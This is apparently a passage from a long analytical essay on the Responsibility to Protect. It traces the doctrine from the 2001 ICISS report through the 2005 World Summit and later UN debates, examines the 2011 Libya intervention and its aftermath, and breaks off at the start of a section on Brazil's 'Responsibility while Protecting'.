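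Franchini and Tzanakopoulos object to the word "legitimate" more than to the war. They call it a "weasel word" that sounds agreeable only because nobody has settled what it means or who decides when it applies. This is a fair criticism of the slogan but less fair to the commission, whose principles are specific enough that a reader can use them to argue against its conclusion.

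## The Responsibility to Protect, 2001 to 2005: from a commission's proposal to a UN commitment

Kofi Annan's questions about Rwanda and Kosovo still had no agreed answer in September 2000, when Canada announced the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS). Its twelve members included Klaus Naumann, a German general who chaired NATO's Military Committee when the bombing of Yugoslavia began, and the Russian politician Vladimir Lukin. The commission held meetings in twelve cities, including Beijing, New Delhi and Cairo, and agreed unanimously on a report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001). The co-chairs, Gareth Evans and Mohamed Sahnoun, admitted that some members had wanted more room for intervention without the Security Council's approval and others less. The commission settled on a compromise it thought was "politically achievable".

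### From a right to a responsibility

ICISS began by changing the vocabulary. It thought that debating a "right to intervene" focused on the intervener's perspective, neglected prevention and rebuilding, and made objectors sound inhumane. It also avoided "humanitarian intervention", partly because relief agencies did not want the word "humanitarian" attached to military action.

ICISS proposed to speak of a "responsibility to protect" instead. The idea came from the Sudanese diplomat Francis Deng, who had argued that sovereignty gives a state duties towards its own people as well as protection from outsiders. Under the proposal, each state has the first responsibility to protect its population. If it is unable or unwilling, or is itself the perpetrator, a residual responsibility falls on the "broader community of states". That responsibility covers preventing atrocities, reacting to them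 and rebuilding afterwards, and ICISS ranked prevention first.

ICISS conceded that new words would not settle who may use force, or when, but they did change what a government has to explain. A government that is killing its own people can invoke its sovereignty against a claimed right to intervene, but this is harder to do if sovereignty includes a duty to protect them. The weakness is that the responsibility falls on the community of states as a whole, not on any particular state. In 1994 every government could have agreed that the world had a responsibility to protect the Tutsi, and still waited for another to send troops.

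### Six criteria for using force

ICISS set six conditions for military intervention: just cause, right intention, last resort, proportional means, reasonable prospects and right authority.

Just cause requires large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing, under way or imminent. ICISS declined to put a number on "large scale". The loss of life need not involve genocidal intent or killing by the state, so mass starvation after a government collapses can qualify, as can a natural disaster that a government refuses to deal with. Racial discrimination, the jailing of opponents and the overthrow of an elected government do not qualify. Under this test, ECOWAS would have needed another ground for entering Gambia in 2017, such as the elected president's invitation.

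ICISS thought it morally untenable to make rescuers wait until a genocide had begun. But acting early means acting on weaker evidence, as with Dallaire's single informant in January 1994. Ideally, an impartial body outside government would report the facts. The International Committee of the Red Cross was the obvious candidate, but it refused the role because it must stay out of political decisions to work everywhere. ICISS settled for reports by UN agencies and fact-finding missions sent by the Council or the Secretary-General.

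Right intention requires that the main purpose be to halt or avert suffering, "whatever other motives intervening states may have". ICISS accepted mixed motives and noted that a government may need some self-interest to justify the cost and risk at home. It judged intention by outward signs, such as whether several states act together, whether the victims want the intervention, and whether neighbouring countries support it. Overthrowing a regime is not a legitimate aim in itself, but disabling its capacity to harm its people may be essential. The Khmer Rouge killed through the whole apparatus of the state, so these two aims would have been hard to separate in Cambodia. The same ambiguity mattered in Libya in 2011, the doctrine's main test.

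Last resort allows interveners to leave a peaceful option untried if they have reasonable grounds for believing it would have failed. This is a more careful standard than the Kosovo commission's claim that diplomacy had been "exhausted". The means they use are proportional if they are the minimum needed to protect people. Interveners should also disturb the country's political system as little as possible.

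"Reasonable prospects" means a fair chance of stopping the suffering without making matters worse or starting a larger war. ICISS acknowledged that this would probably rule out force against any permanent member of the Council, and against other major powers, whatever they did to their own people. It answered the charge of double standards by arguing that being unable to rescue everyone is no reason to rescue no one. This is a good defence of any single rescue, but a less convincing defence of the whole arrangement to governments that know they could become targets while Russia, China and the United States could not.

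### Authority when the Council fails

ICISS devoted a chapter to the sixth criterion, right authority. It had "absolutely no doubt" that no body was better placed than the Security Council to decide on intervention. It said that anyone proposing to intervene should always ask the Council for authorization first, and that the Council should answer promptly and check the facts. This would require states to seek authorization but not to obtain it. NATO did not do even this before intervening in Kosovo.

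ICISS also argued that permanent members that insist on keeping the veto have a weaker case for acting without the Security Council's approval when another member uses its veto against them. It named no states, but the argument applies directly to the United States, Britain and France in 1999.

ICISS suggested two alternatives if the Council rejects a proposal or does not deal with it in a reasonable time. One is an emergency session of the General Assembly, which can be called within 24 hours under the Uniting for Peace procedure. The Assembly cannot order action, but ICISS thought that a vote in favor by an overwhelming majority would give an intervention a high degree of legitimacy and might make the Council reconsider. It doubted that the required two-thirds majority could often be reached, and valued the procedure partly as a way to pressure the Council.

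The other alternative is for a regional organization to act within its own area and seek the Council's approval afterwards, as happened in West Africa. ICISS thought it much more controversial for an organization to act against a non-member, as NATO did against Yugoslavia. It also expected regional organizations to be reluctant to intervene, since "today's intervener could become the object of tomorrow's intervention". African leaders' conduct over Burundi fifteen years later fits this prediction well.

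But all these bodies may fail to act while the killing continues. ICISS judged that no proposals could win general agreement if they recognized interventions that neither the Council nor the Assembly had authorized. It then asked whether international order would suffer more if the Council were bypassed or if people were slaughtered while the Council did nothing. It left the question open and gave the Council two warnings.

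The first warning was that if the Council fails to act in "conscience-shocking situations", other states will probably act without it, and may do so for the wrong reasons or without the necessary precautions. The second was that if a state or coalition acts without the Council, meets all the other criteria and world opinion judges the intervention a success, the UN's standing may suffer serious and lasting harm. The likely reasoning is that each such success would make the Council look dispensable, and the next intervener, perhaps a less scrupulous one, would see less reason to seek its approval.

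These warnings do not permit unauthorized rescue, but a would-be rescuer can still draw on them, because ICISS described what a well-conducted intervention without Council authorization would look like and declined to condemn it. The second warning has force even if one objects that the Council's own inaction did the damage and the rescue only exposed it. States that follow a successful precedent may copy its disregard for the Council without its precautions.

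### What the World Summit accepted

In 2004 a panel appointed by Annan took up the idea in a report, and in 2005 Annan endorsed it in a report of his own. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* notes that neither report asserted any basis for using force to protect people other than the Council's authorization. The panel and Annan still wanted the Council to adopt criteria for its decisions.

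World leaders accepted a much-changed version of the commission's proposal, the responsibility to protect (R2P), in paragraphs 138 and 139 of the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005), which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 16 September.

| | ICISS, 2001 | World Summit, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that can justify force | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, whatever the cause | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity |
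| Failure by the state | It is unable or unwilling to act, or is the perpetrator | It is "manifestly failing" to protect its people, and peaceful means are inadequate |
| Criteria for using force | Five, besides right authority | None; the Council decides "on a case-by-case basis" |
| Who may authorize force | The Council first, then possibly the Assembly or a regional body | The Council, cooperating with regional bodies "as appropriate" |
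| Veto | Restraint unless vital interests are at stake | No provision |
| If the Council does not act | A warning that states may act anyway | No provision |
| After an intervention | A responsibility to rebuild | No separate responsibility |

In paragraph 138, each state accepts a responsibility to protect its own population from the four crimes, which includes preventing incitement to them. The states commit to this firmly, saying "we accept that responsibility and will act in accordance with it". Other states should help each state meet that responsibility.

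Paragraph 139 is more guarded. Its first sentence gives the international community a responsibility to use "diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means". On coercion, governments declare only that they are "prepared to take collective action". They thus accept no responsibility to use force when peaceful means fail. Before the summit, the American ambassador, John Bolton, had objected to any wording that would oblige states or the Council to intervene. The paragraph's phrase "case-by-case" adds to the Council's discretion, since acting in one crisis does not commit it to acting in the next.

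The list of four crimes is narrower than ICISS's just cause threshold because it leaves out famine and natural disaster unless crimes are involved. It is also wider, since a single killing can be a war crime, so the words "manifestly failing" have to serve as the test of how grave a situation must be. They also shift attention from a government's intentions to the results, which outsiders can observe more easily. But a manifest failure has usually already begun, so the phrase fits imminent atrocities less well than ICISS's wording did, and governments with doubts can use "manifestly" to argue that the evidence is not yet clear.

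*Whither the Responsibility to Protect?* (2006), by Alex Bellamy, traces how the criteria for using force were dropped. The United States did not want to bind itself on when it would use force, while Russia and China feared that states would use agreed criteria to bypass the Council. Both fears were reasonable, since criteria can restrain authorized interventions and also encourage unauthorized ones. Without them, the Council has no agreed standard for making its decisions, and others have none for judging them.

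The summit text also does not address what happens if the Council fails to act. This omission probably leaves the law unchanged, as a defender of unauthorized rescue might argue, but then R2P adds nothing to the case for acting alone. Sulyok (2014), in *Interpretative Challenges in the 2005 World Summit Outcome*, describes ICISS as having meant to marginalize the old doctrine of humanitarian intervention. The summit went further in marginalizing it than ICISS had.

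The United Nations calls the two paragraphs a political commitment that rests on existing legal duties. In 2009 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon reported on how to carry it out, and arranged its content in three "pillars":

1. Each state protects its own population from the four crimes.
2. Other states help it to do so, for example by training its police or mediating its disputes.
3. When a state manifestly fails, other states respond "in a timely and decisive manner", through the UN and in accordance with the Charter.

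The Stanley Center, an American policy organization, stresses that a response under the third pillar can draw on the whole range of UN tools, beginning with peaceful ones, although people often equate the pillar with military intervention. Ban's arrangement made R2P easier for cautious governments to support, because most of it concerns help that a state has agreed to receive, but it did not restore the criteria for force.

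### The legal duty to prevent genocide

Parties to the 1948 Genocide Convention have a legally binding duty to prevent genocide. In 2007, the International Court of Justice explained what this duty requires, in Bosnia's case against Serbia. The Court found that Serbia had neither committed the genocide at Srebrenica nor been complicit in it. But it ruled that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide, because Serbia had great influence over the Bosnian Serbs, knew of the serious risk, and did nothing to stop them.

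The Court held that a state must use "all means reasonably available" to prevent genocide, though it need not succeed. How much it must do depends on its capacity to influence those likely to commit the crime, which depends on factors such as distance and political ties. The duty begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. A state cannot excuse itself by proving that its own efforts would have failed, because the combined efforts of several states might have worked. The ruling partly fills the gap in ICISS's idea of a residual responsibility, since it identifies particular states and requires more of those that can do more.

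The judgment did not extend the duty to crimes against humanity or war crimes, and a state breaches it only if genocide takes place. Bosnia received no compensation, because the Court could not conclude that Serbian pressure would have prevented the massacre. Most important for unauthorized rescue, the Court added that every state "may only act within the limits permitted by international law". Annan's imagined coalition would therefore have had to warn, press and lobby as hard as it could, but the duty would not have authorized it to send troops.

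### Proposals to restrain the veto

ICISS took up a senior official's idea for a code of conduct among the permanent members, one of which he represented. A permanent member would not veto a resolution to stop a humanitarian crisis if a majority supported it, unless that member claimed that its vital national interests were involved. The exception is large because each member decides for itself when to claim it. Laurent Fabius, then France's foreign minister, kept a similar exception in 2013 when he proposed that the permanent members suspend the veto in cases of mass atrocity. The Secretary-General would decide whether a case qualified if at least fifty states asked.

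Two voluntary pledges followed in 2015. France and Mexico asked the permanent members not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and by July 2026 their initiative had the support of 118 states, according to the United Nations' *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly*. The other pledge, a code of conduct drafted by a group of smaller states called ACT, also applies to the Council's elected members. Its signatories promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution to prevent or end mass atrocities. France and Britain signed it, but the United States, Russia and China, the only members that still cast vetoes, did not.

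Since 2022 the General Assembly has also met to debate each veto, which obliges the member that cast it to explain its vote publicly but does not overturn the veto. In the Assembly's 2026 debate on R2P, the European Union urged governments to use Uniting for Peace when the Security Council is deadlocked (United Nations, *General Assembly*).

If states kept a pledge not to veto proposals to stop atrocities, the case for unauthorized rescue would also be weaker. Such proposals would then fail only for lack of votes, and a would-be rescuer has less reason to ignore that than a single veto.

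### Does the doctrine still matter?

The General Assembly marked R2P's twentieth anniversary in the summer of 2025 with a debate in which defenders mostly blamed governments for failing to act on it. Ghana's delegate spoke of "a crisis of confidence, not of its ideals, but of its implementation". Costa Rica's noted that UN bodies had mentioned R2P in more than 215 resolutions, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2025 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2025). That is good evidence that governments accept the language, but it does little to show that they protect anyone. In his report for the debate, the Secretary-General wrote that atrocity crimes had increased.

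Two permanent members attacked the doctrine itself. Russia's delegate called it an instrument that "the collective West" uses to interfere in other states, and cited Libya. The American delegate said that it "opens the door to selective, politicized action", and that the United States would always follow its national interest, as Inter Press Service's *Does the UN Overstep Its Responsibility to Protect Mandate?* (2025) reports. Both complained of selective use, but Russia objected to what Western states had done in the doctrine's name, while the United States did not want the doctrine to shape its own decisions. Their opposition matters more than that of most members because, under the summit text, any use of force depends on the Security Council, where both have a veto.

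When the Assembly returned to R2P on 6 July 2026, most speakers again supported it. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026) counts 50 states and two regional organizations that spoke on behalf of 89 countries. The Centre campaigns for R2P and runs the secretariat of its supporters' group at the UN. The 89 countries are fewer than half of the UN's members, so the "overwhelming majority" the Centre reports is a majority of the speakers only. Even so, open hostility was rare. Myanmar's delegate asked for a Chapter VII resolution on his own country, where he said more than 8,000 people had been killed since the 2021 coup.

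Both supporters and critics complained of double standards. Twenty speakers, representing 68 states, raised Gaza and the rest of the Occupied Palestinian Territory. The supporters wanted more consistent action, while Iran's delegate wanted governments to abandon the concept and enforce existing law. Aref (2026), in *Delegation's Statement at General Assembly*, claimed that members had "never arrived at a common ground" on R2P and that states had used it to justify violations of sovereignty. The first claim is hard to reconcile with a text that the Assembly adopted without a vote, although governments plainly disagree about how to apply it. The second has some basis, but the American and Israeli war on Iran that year, which took up much of his statement, is a poor example because Washington justified it mainly as self-defence.

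Cuba's delegate raised a better objection, arguing that no clear criteria determine who decides when the principle applies, so powerful states can apply it arbitrarily. The summit settled that the decision to authorize force belongs to the Council, but not what standard the Council should use or how anyone should check what interveners do with its permission. ICISS's criteria would have given governments a common standard for both, though not an impartial judge. Brazil proposed reviving some of the criteria in 2011, after NATO had used the Council's authorization in Libya.

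## Libya, 2011: an authorized rescue that became regime change

Unlike the coalition Annan imagined for Rwanda, the coalition that intervened in Libya in March 2011 had the Security Council's permission. The Council had never before authorized force to protect people from a functioning government that objected. Within seven months Libya's government had fallen, its leader was dead, and several states that had let the resolution pass were accusing NATO of abusing it.

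### From the first protests to Gaddafi's death

Protests began in Benghazi, the largest city in eastern Libya, on 15 February 2011, soon after uprisings had forced out the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt. Within about a week Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled since 1969, had lost most of the east. People still dispute who started the violence. The American political scientist Alan Kuperman, a prominent critic of the war, claims in the Belfer Center policy brief *Lessons from Libya* that the uprising was "armed and violent from the start". George Joffé, a North Africa specialist who is also critical of the case for war, told British MPs in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015) that demonstrations came first and that the police "reacted very badly".

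On 26 February the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1970, which imposed an arms embargo, froze the assets of Gaddafi's family and referred Libya to the International Criminal Court. Gaddafi's forces regrouped, retook several coastal towns and by mid-March were approaching Benghazi. The African Union appointed a committee to mediate. On 12 March the Arab League asked the Council for a no-fly zone.

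On the evening of 17 March, France's foreign minister, Alain Juppé, told the Council that it had "perhaps only a matter of hours". Resolution 1973 passed with ten votes, one more than it needed, while Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The resolution, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011), authorized states to use "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and populated areas "under threat of attack", including Benghazi, but excluded "a foreign occupation force of any form". It also banned flights over Libya, demanded a ceasefire and backed mediation.

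Members who voted in favour said the only aim was to protect civilians, but the abstainers had wider doubts. Russia's ambassador complained that nobody had explained who would enforce the measures or what their limits would be. China's questions had also gone unanswered, but it did not want to defy the Arab League. India objected that members were acting on "very little clear information" because the UN's envoy had not yet reported. Brazil thought the resolution went beyond what the Arab League had requested and might harm the civilians it was meant to protect. Germany saw a risk that participating states could be drawn into a long war.

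French aircraft attacked government vehicles outside Benghazi on 19 March, while American and British missiles hit air defences. NATO took command of the whole operation at the end of the month. The rebels captured Tripoli, the capital, in late August. On 20 October NATO aircraft struck a convoy leaving Sirte, Gaddafi's home town. Fighters from Misrata then found Gaddafi hiding in a drainage pipe and killed him.

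### The evidence of a coming massacre

Gaddafi's words did most to persuade foreign governments that he would slaughter people in Benghazi. On 22 February he promised on television to hunt his opponents down street by street. On 17 March he said on the radio that his troops were coming that night and would show no mercy to those who resisted, but would spare anyone who laid down their weapons. UN News mentioned his threat to storm the city in its report on the vote, *Security Council authorizes ‘all necessary measures’ to protect civilians in Libya*. *The Catastrophic Failure of Intervention in Libya* plays down the threats on the grounds that he made them on 22 February, almost a month before the resolution, but that argument leaves out the speech of 17 March.

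The conduct of his forces was less alarming than his speeches. Alison Pargeter, an analyst who gave evidence alongside Joffé, pointed out that they had already retaken Ajdabiya and other eastern towns without a large-scale massacre. Early in the uprising, Gaddafi had sent one of his sons to Benghazi with promises of development money and had released Islamist prisoners to appease their supporters. Pargeter thought killing civilians in Benghazi would have turned eastern tribes he relied on against him. Joffé added that perhaps only a third of the army was fit to fight, so the feared massacre would have been hard to carry out.

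Government troops had entered Ajdabiya, Pargeter's best example, only on 15 March, and two days later nobody in New York could have known much about how they would treat it. She also expected Gaddafi to show armed rebels "no mercy whatsoever", and said the recapture of Benghazi "would have been bloody". Thousands of men in the city had taken up arms in the previous month, and troops searching houses would have had trouble telling them from their neighbours. Gaddafi's guards had killed some 1,200 inmates at Tripoli's Abu Salim prison in 1996. Joffé set that massacre aside as a separate incident with causes inside the prison, but it bears on what might have happened to rebels who surrendered.

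The casualty figures come mainly from Misrata, a western city that rebels held while government forces besieged it. Its hospitals recorded about 257 people killed and 949 wounded in the first seven weeks, and the wounded included only 22 women and eight children. Kuperman infers that government forces were aiming at fighters, since indiscriminate fire would have hit far more women and children. The figures are good evidence against random slaughter in Misrata, although women and children may have stayed indoors more. They are weaker evidence about what would have happened in a captured city, because a massacre can leave few women among the dead. At Srebrenica the killers first separated the men and boys from the women, and almost all the dead were men and boys.

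Many of the reports then circulating were false or exaggerated. MERIP (2012) pointed out that Human Rights Watch had counted 233 deaths when Libya's deputy ambassador to the UN defected in February and warned of genocide. Pargeter recalled Arab television channels reporting air strikes on people in Benghazi that had not happened, and rumours of African mercenaries sent to murder families. Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office maintained in written evidence to the inquiry that Gaddafi had begun air strikes to prepare for an assault on the city. The two accounts may refer to different weeks, since the television reports were from February and the assault came in March. Critics often cite another story, that Gaddafi issued Viagra to his soldiers so that they could commit mass rape. Investigators found no good evidence for it, but it spread widely only in late April, too late to have influenced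 the vote.

The evidence available on 17 March indicated that bloody reprisals in Benghazi were likely, but it gave much less support to the fear that Gaddafi would kill tens of thousands of civilians.

### The House of Commons inquiry and the replies to it

The Foreign Affairs Committee published its report on 14 September 2016 and the government replied on 25 November, according to UK Parliament's *Libya*. The committee concluded that the available evidence did not support the claim that Gaddafi would have ordered a massacre in Benghazi. It also found that ministers had acted on "erroneous assumptions" and had not properly analysed the rebellion. DW's *David Cameron blamed for flawed Libya intervention* (2016) reported the findings as an indictment of the former prime minister, who had resigned from Parliament days earlier.

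The government did not accept this account of the threat. According to The New Arab's *Britain on the defensive over 'failed Libya intervention'*, it answered that Gaddafi was unpredictable and "had the means and motivation to carry out his threats", and that the campaign had "undoubtedly" saved lives. "Undoubtedly" is too strong, because no one can know what would have happened in an attack that never took place. The committee's chairman, Crispin Blunt, accepted that a desire to protect civilians had initially driven British policy. But in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions* (2016), he said ministers had not understood what the intervention might lead to, including the collapse of the state.

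Others objected that the committee was judging with hindsight. Liam Fox, the defence secretary in 2011, had told it that the potential threat to civilians was enough to warrant a resolution (Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016)). Months before the report, War on the Rocks' *Lessons in Statecraft Still to Be Learned* (2016) had noted how easily commentators condemned the war once they knew how it had ended. The objection has some force against the finding about the massacre, because a government that waits for proof of a coming massacre will usually act too late to prevent it. Ministers also could not have used the Misrata hospital figures in March 2011, since Human Rights Watch published them that April.

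It does little to rebut the finding that ministers did not analyse the rebellion. On the night of the vote, India complained about the lack of information. Pargeter said she had been shocked that nobody in London seemed to be asking why people had risen in Benghazi but not in Tripoli. The answer would have mattered a great deal in planning to help one part of the country defeat the other.

Lawyers for Justice in Libya (2016) made a different criticism, that the report gave human rights too little weight. This is a reasonable objection to the question the committee chose. Focusing mainly on whether Gaddafi would have massacred civilians can make the alternative to intervention sound better than it was, because people in a city recaptured without a massacre would still have faced arrests, torture and executions.

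### How protection became support for the rebels

The air strikes of 19 March stopped the advance on Benghazi within about a day. General David Richards, then head of Britain's armed forces, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that he had tried to build points into the campaign where it could pause so that politics could "reassert itself". He denied that he had simply wanted to end the campaign once the city was safe. Political leaders did not take the opportunity to pause.

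The war continued because Gaddafi's forces were besieging Misrata and attacking towns in the western mountains. In April Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France, wrote in a joint article that the mandate did not include removing Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. The African Union proposed a ceasefire and talks that month. Gaddafi accepted in principle, but the rebels refused any plan that left him in office, and with NATO's support they were strong enough to do so.

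Help for the rebels grew more direct over the summer. France dropped weapons to fighters in the mountains, and Qatar sent arms and hundreds of soldiers. British and French special forces also worked with the rebels. NATO aircraft struck ahead of rebel advances, and the final offensives on Tripoli and Sirte depended on these strikes.

Defenders of the campaign argue that all this fell within the mandate. They say the resolution covers civilians "under threat of attack", so states did not have to wait for an attack to begin, and Gaddafi was a threat as long as he had an army and refused to stop using it. The British government made this argument in its reply to the MPs, calling strikes on military sites "entirely appropriate" because Gaddafi had not carried out a ceasefire, according to Middle East Eye's *UK government rejects MPs' criticism of Libya intervention*. The resolution rules out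 an occupation force but no other means. It also allows protective measures "notwithstanding" the arms embargo, which the American and British governments took as permission to supply the rebels in some circumstances. Even Germany, which abstained, told the Council that Gaddafi and his associates "must relinquish power immediately".

Opponents answer that "all necessary measures" must be read with the purpose that follows it, which was to protect civilians. The Council demanded a ceasefire, without exempting the rebels, and supported talks on political reform, which would be hard to hold with a government that the intervening states were trying to destroy. Opponents also argue that excluding an occupation did not authorize every other use of force. South Africa voted in favour and told the Council that it hoped states would implement the resolution's "letter and spirit" in full, but later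 accused NATO of going well beyond both. Kuperman argues that NATO attacked retreating troops and troops in Sirte who threatened no civilians, and kept helping the rebels while they rejected ceasefires.

The permissive reading seems right for the spring. Nobody could have protected Misrata for long without destroying the artillery around it and disrupting the commands that directed it, and ICISS had allowed for disabling a regime's capacity to harm its people. The argument was much weaker by September. Gaddafi had lost the capital and most of his army, and the civilians in greatest danger included those in Sirte, which the rebels were shelling. In August militias from Misrata had driven some 30,000 people, most of them black Libyans, out of Tawergha. The mandate covered these civilians too, but NATO did not use force to protect them from the side it was helping.

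Joffé told the MPs that NATO's targeting staff "felt very badly" about the strike on Gaddafi's convoy, which they said others had ordered, and would have agreed that it breached the resolution. His account is second-hand. NATO said publicly that the convoy carried armed men who threatened civilians. Armed men leaving a lost battle might have gone on to attack someone, but by that standard almost any armed loyalist remained a lawful target until the war ended.

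Joffé and Pargeter both thought that Britain and France, at least, had wanted to be rid of Gaddafi from the start. If so, the usual term, "mandate drift", makes the change sound more accidental than it was. The committee, by contrast, described a limited intervention that had drifted into an opportunist policy of regime change. Either way, the resolution made the change easy because it had no end date, and the United States, Britain and France, which were all taking part in the bombing, could each have vetoed any new resolution to narrow or end the authorization. The Council ended it only after Gaddafi's death. Brazil responded that November by proposing closer supervision of those authorized to intervene.

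### Civilians killed by NATO

NATO flew more than 9,000 strike missions and killed far fewer civilians than it had in Yugoslavia. A UN commission of inquiry examined 20 air strikes and found that five had killed a total of 60 civilians. It concluded that NATO had taken great care to avoid such deaths. Human Rights Watch documented 72 civilian deaths in eight strikes. The worst strike hit the village of Majer on 8 August, where both investigations counted 34 dead, including people who had come to help after the first bombs fell. These are minimum figures, because neither team visited every place NATO had bombed.

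At several sites the investigators found no sign of a military target. NATO insisted that it had attacked only legitimate targets and that it could not confirm who had died without a mandate to operate on the ground. This was a poor excuse once the war had ended, when the new government would have admitted NATO's investigators. Still, the deaths caused directly by NATO's strikes are a small part of the case against the intervention, which rests mainly on how many people died in the war NATO prolonged.

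### Kuperman's estimate

Kuperman (2013), in *A Model Humanitarian Intervention?*, estimates that the intervention made the war about six times as long and multiplied its death toll by seven to ten. He argues that by mid-March Gaddafi controlled most of the country again, the rebels were retreating towards Egypt, and the war was about to end after some six weeks and 1,000 deaths. With NATO's help the rebels recovered and fought for seven more months, which brought the war to about 36 weeks and the death toll to at least 8,000.

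His figure for the deaths that did occur is cautious. Estimates after the war ran as high as 30,000. In early 2013 the new Libyan government, which had no reason to undercount its own losses, reported 4,700 dead on its side and another 2,100 people missing from both sides. Loyalist deaths may have been similar in number.

The estimates of six weeks and 1,000 deaths are much less certain, because they describe a war that did not happen. They assume Gaddafi's army would have taken Benghazi, a city of well over half a million people, quickly and with little killing. The army failed to take Misrata, a smaller city, in three months, although NATO was bombing the besiegers for most of that time. The critics' arguments are also in tension, because an army as weak as Joffé described would have struggled both to carry out a massacre and to win the war by the end of March.

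A government victory would not necessarily have stopped the killing either. Brookings' *Everyone says the Libya intervention was a failure. They're wrong* argues that anyone who had taken up arms faced capture or death under Gaddafi and so had no incentive to accept defeat. It considers a long and worsening war like Syria's the likeliest result, and Obama said much the same in 2014. The Cato Institute, defending Kuperman, considers a government victory the likeliest outcome. It says that if the rebels had held out, people would probably have kept dying at about the 2011 rate, roughly a fifth of Syria's annual toll. It also points out that foreign support for Syria's rebels helped make that war so deadly.

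The comparison with Syria is speculative, as the Cato Institute says. But Cato's alternative assumption, that the war would have continued at its 2011 pace without NATO, does not support Kuperman's estimate. In that case, as many people would have died by October as actually did, and the intervention would not have increased the death toll. Kuperman's sevenfold increase depends entirely on the assumption that the government would have won quickly without the intervention.

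On Kuperman's figures, the intervention saved lives only if a government victory would have led to more than about 7,000 further deaths. A massacre on the scale of Srebrenica would have been enough, and so would a few years of insurgency. The evidence on Benghazi makes such a massacre unlikely, but it has little bearing on whether an insurgency would have followed, and eastern Libya had the weapons and grievances for one. Kuperman may well be right that the intervention caused more deaths than it prevented in 2011, but his ratio is better read as the result of one plausible scenario than as a measurement.

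Kuperman's totals also count a soldier killed in battle the same as a prisoner shot after surrendering. That is proper in a count of lives, but it leaves out part of what a rescuer is trying to prevent. *Who Lost Libya?* (2015), a reply in *Foreign Affairs* by two former Obama administration officials, granted that nobody who had worked on Libya since Gaddafi's fall was satisfied with the results, but rejected his verdict that the intervention was "an abject failure".

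### Libya after Gaddafi

At first the outcome looked tolerable, and Libyans voted in a largely peaceful election in July 2012. But the militias that had won the war kept their weapons, and looters emptied Gaddafi's arsenals. Common Dreams (2013) reported that Peter Bouckaert of Human Rights Watch thought perhaps ten times more weapons had escaped government control in Libya than in Iraq, Somalia or Afghanistan. Fighters who had served Gaddafi took some of these weapons to Mali, where the weapons helped start a war in 2012. In September 2012, militants in Benghazi killed the American ambassador.

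In April 2014, Mulcaire's *Libya* still called the campaign a good intervention, though not a model one. The next month a former general, Khalifa Haftar, opened an offensive in Benghazi, and by late summer Libya had two rival governments. Islamic State took over Sirte in 2015. The Foreign Office reported that more than 170,000 migrants reached the European Union by the central Mediterranean route in 2014, four times as many as the year before, most of them apparently from Libya. In 2019 Haftar attacked Tripoli with Russian, Egyptian and Emirati support, and Turkey sent forces to stop him. A ceasefire in October 2020 ended the large-scale fighting but did not reunite the country, and the national elections planned for December 2021 did not take place. When American and Israeli forces attacked Iran in 2026, people asked whether Iran would become "another Libya". According to the Atlantic Council's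 *Three lessons from Libya for the war in Iran*, they remember the 2011 campaign as an operational success that ended in political collapse.

It is hard to say how much of this NATO caused. Gaddafi left few institutions that could outlast him, and the second civil war began almost three years after the first ended, in a quarrel among Libyans and their foreign sponsors. But the interveners could have foreseen that overthrowing such a ruler would leave armed groups in charge. The resolution ruled out occupation, Libya's new leaders asked for technical advice but not foreign troops, and the governments that had bombed Libya gladly agreed.

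Libya received little help after the intervention, as Britain's efforts show. In 2013 the G8, a group of large economies, agreed to help train more than 7,000 Libyan troops, and Britain offered to take up to 2,000. According to the Foreign Office, 328 arrived at a barracks in Cambridgeshire in June 2014, and the government sent them home early after some committed offences. British officials delivered only the first phase of a £62.5 million programme for Libya's security, justice and defence before the fighting stopped it.

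### The Council's votes on Syria

The Syrian government had begun shooting protesters in March 2011, the month of the Libya vote. On 4 October, while fighting continued in Sirte, Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution condemning the crackdown. Brazil, India, Lebanon and South Africa abstained. The draft did not authorize force, but Russia's ambassador told the Council that it could not treat Syria separately from what had happened in Libya. Russia and China vetoed further drafts on Syria in February and July 2012, and in 2014 they blocked a referral to the International Criminal Court.

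The Foreign Office told the MPs' inquiry that resolution 1973 had made no "significant difference" to the Council's decisions overall, though opponents of action on Syria had added it to their arguments. Britain had an interest in playing down the damage, but Russia did have other reasons to protect Syria, which bought its weapons and gave it a naval base on the Mediterranean. Russia and China had also jointly vetoed draft resolutions on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, before NATO bombed Libya. Russia would probably have shielded the Syrian government anyway, but Libya gave it an argument that other states found persuasive.

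South Africa's votes are better evidence of real distrust, because it had supported resolution 1973 and had much less at stake in Syria. South Africa and India both abstained on the October 2011 draft, then voted for the February 2012 draft after its sponsors had made clear that it did not authorize force. Libya seems to have made these governments wary of authorizing force, or of approving anything that powerful states might later treat as authorization, more than it made them unwilling to condemn a government for killing its people.

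## Brazil's "Responsibility while Protecting": holding authorized interveners to account

By the summer of 2011, several members of the Security Council thought NATO was abusing the permission they had let it have in Libya. They could not withdraw that permission, because resolution 1973 had no end date and the interveners could veto any change to it. The lawyer David Caron had named this power the "reverse veto" in 1993. Galbraith (2015) explains in *Ending Security Council Resolutions* that it favours whichever permanent member most likes the existing text, especially one that is also carrying it out.

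Brazil had abstained on the Libyan resolution, and on 21 September 2011 its president, Dilma Rousseff, complained to the General Assembly that "we hear little about responsibility in protecting". Most states did not share her criticism. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2011), only a small minority complained in that session that the African Union had too little time to mediate. GPPi's *Brazil as a Norm Entrepeneur* (2013) recounts that young diplomats in Brazil's foreign ministry then drafted a concept note, which their ambassador presented to the Security Council on 9 November.

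### What the note proposed

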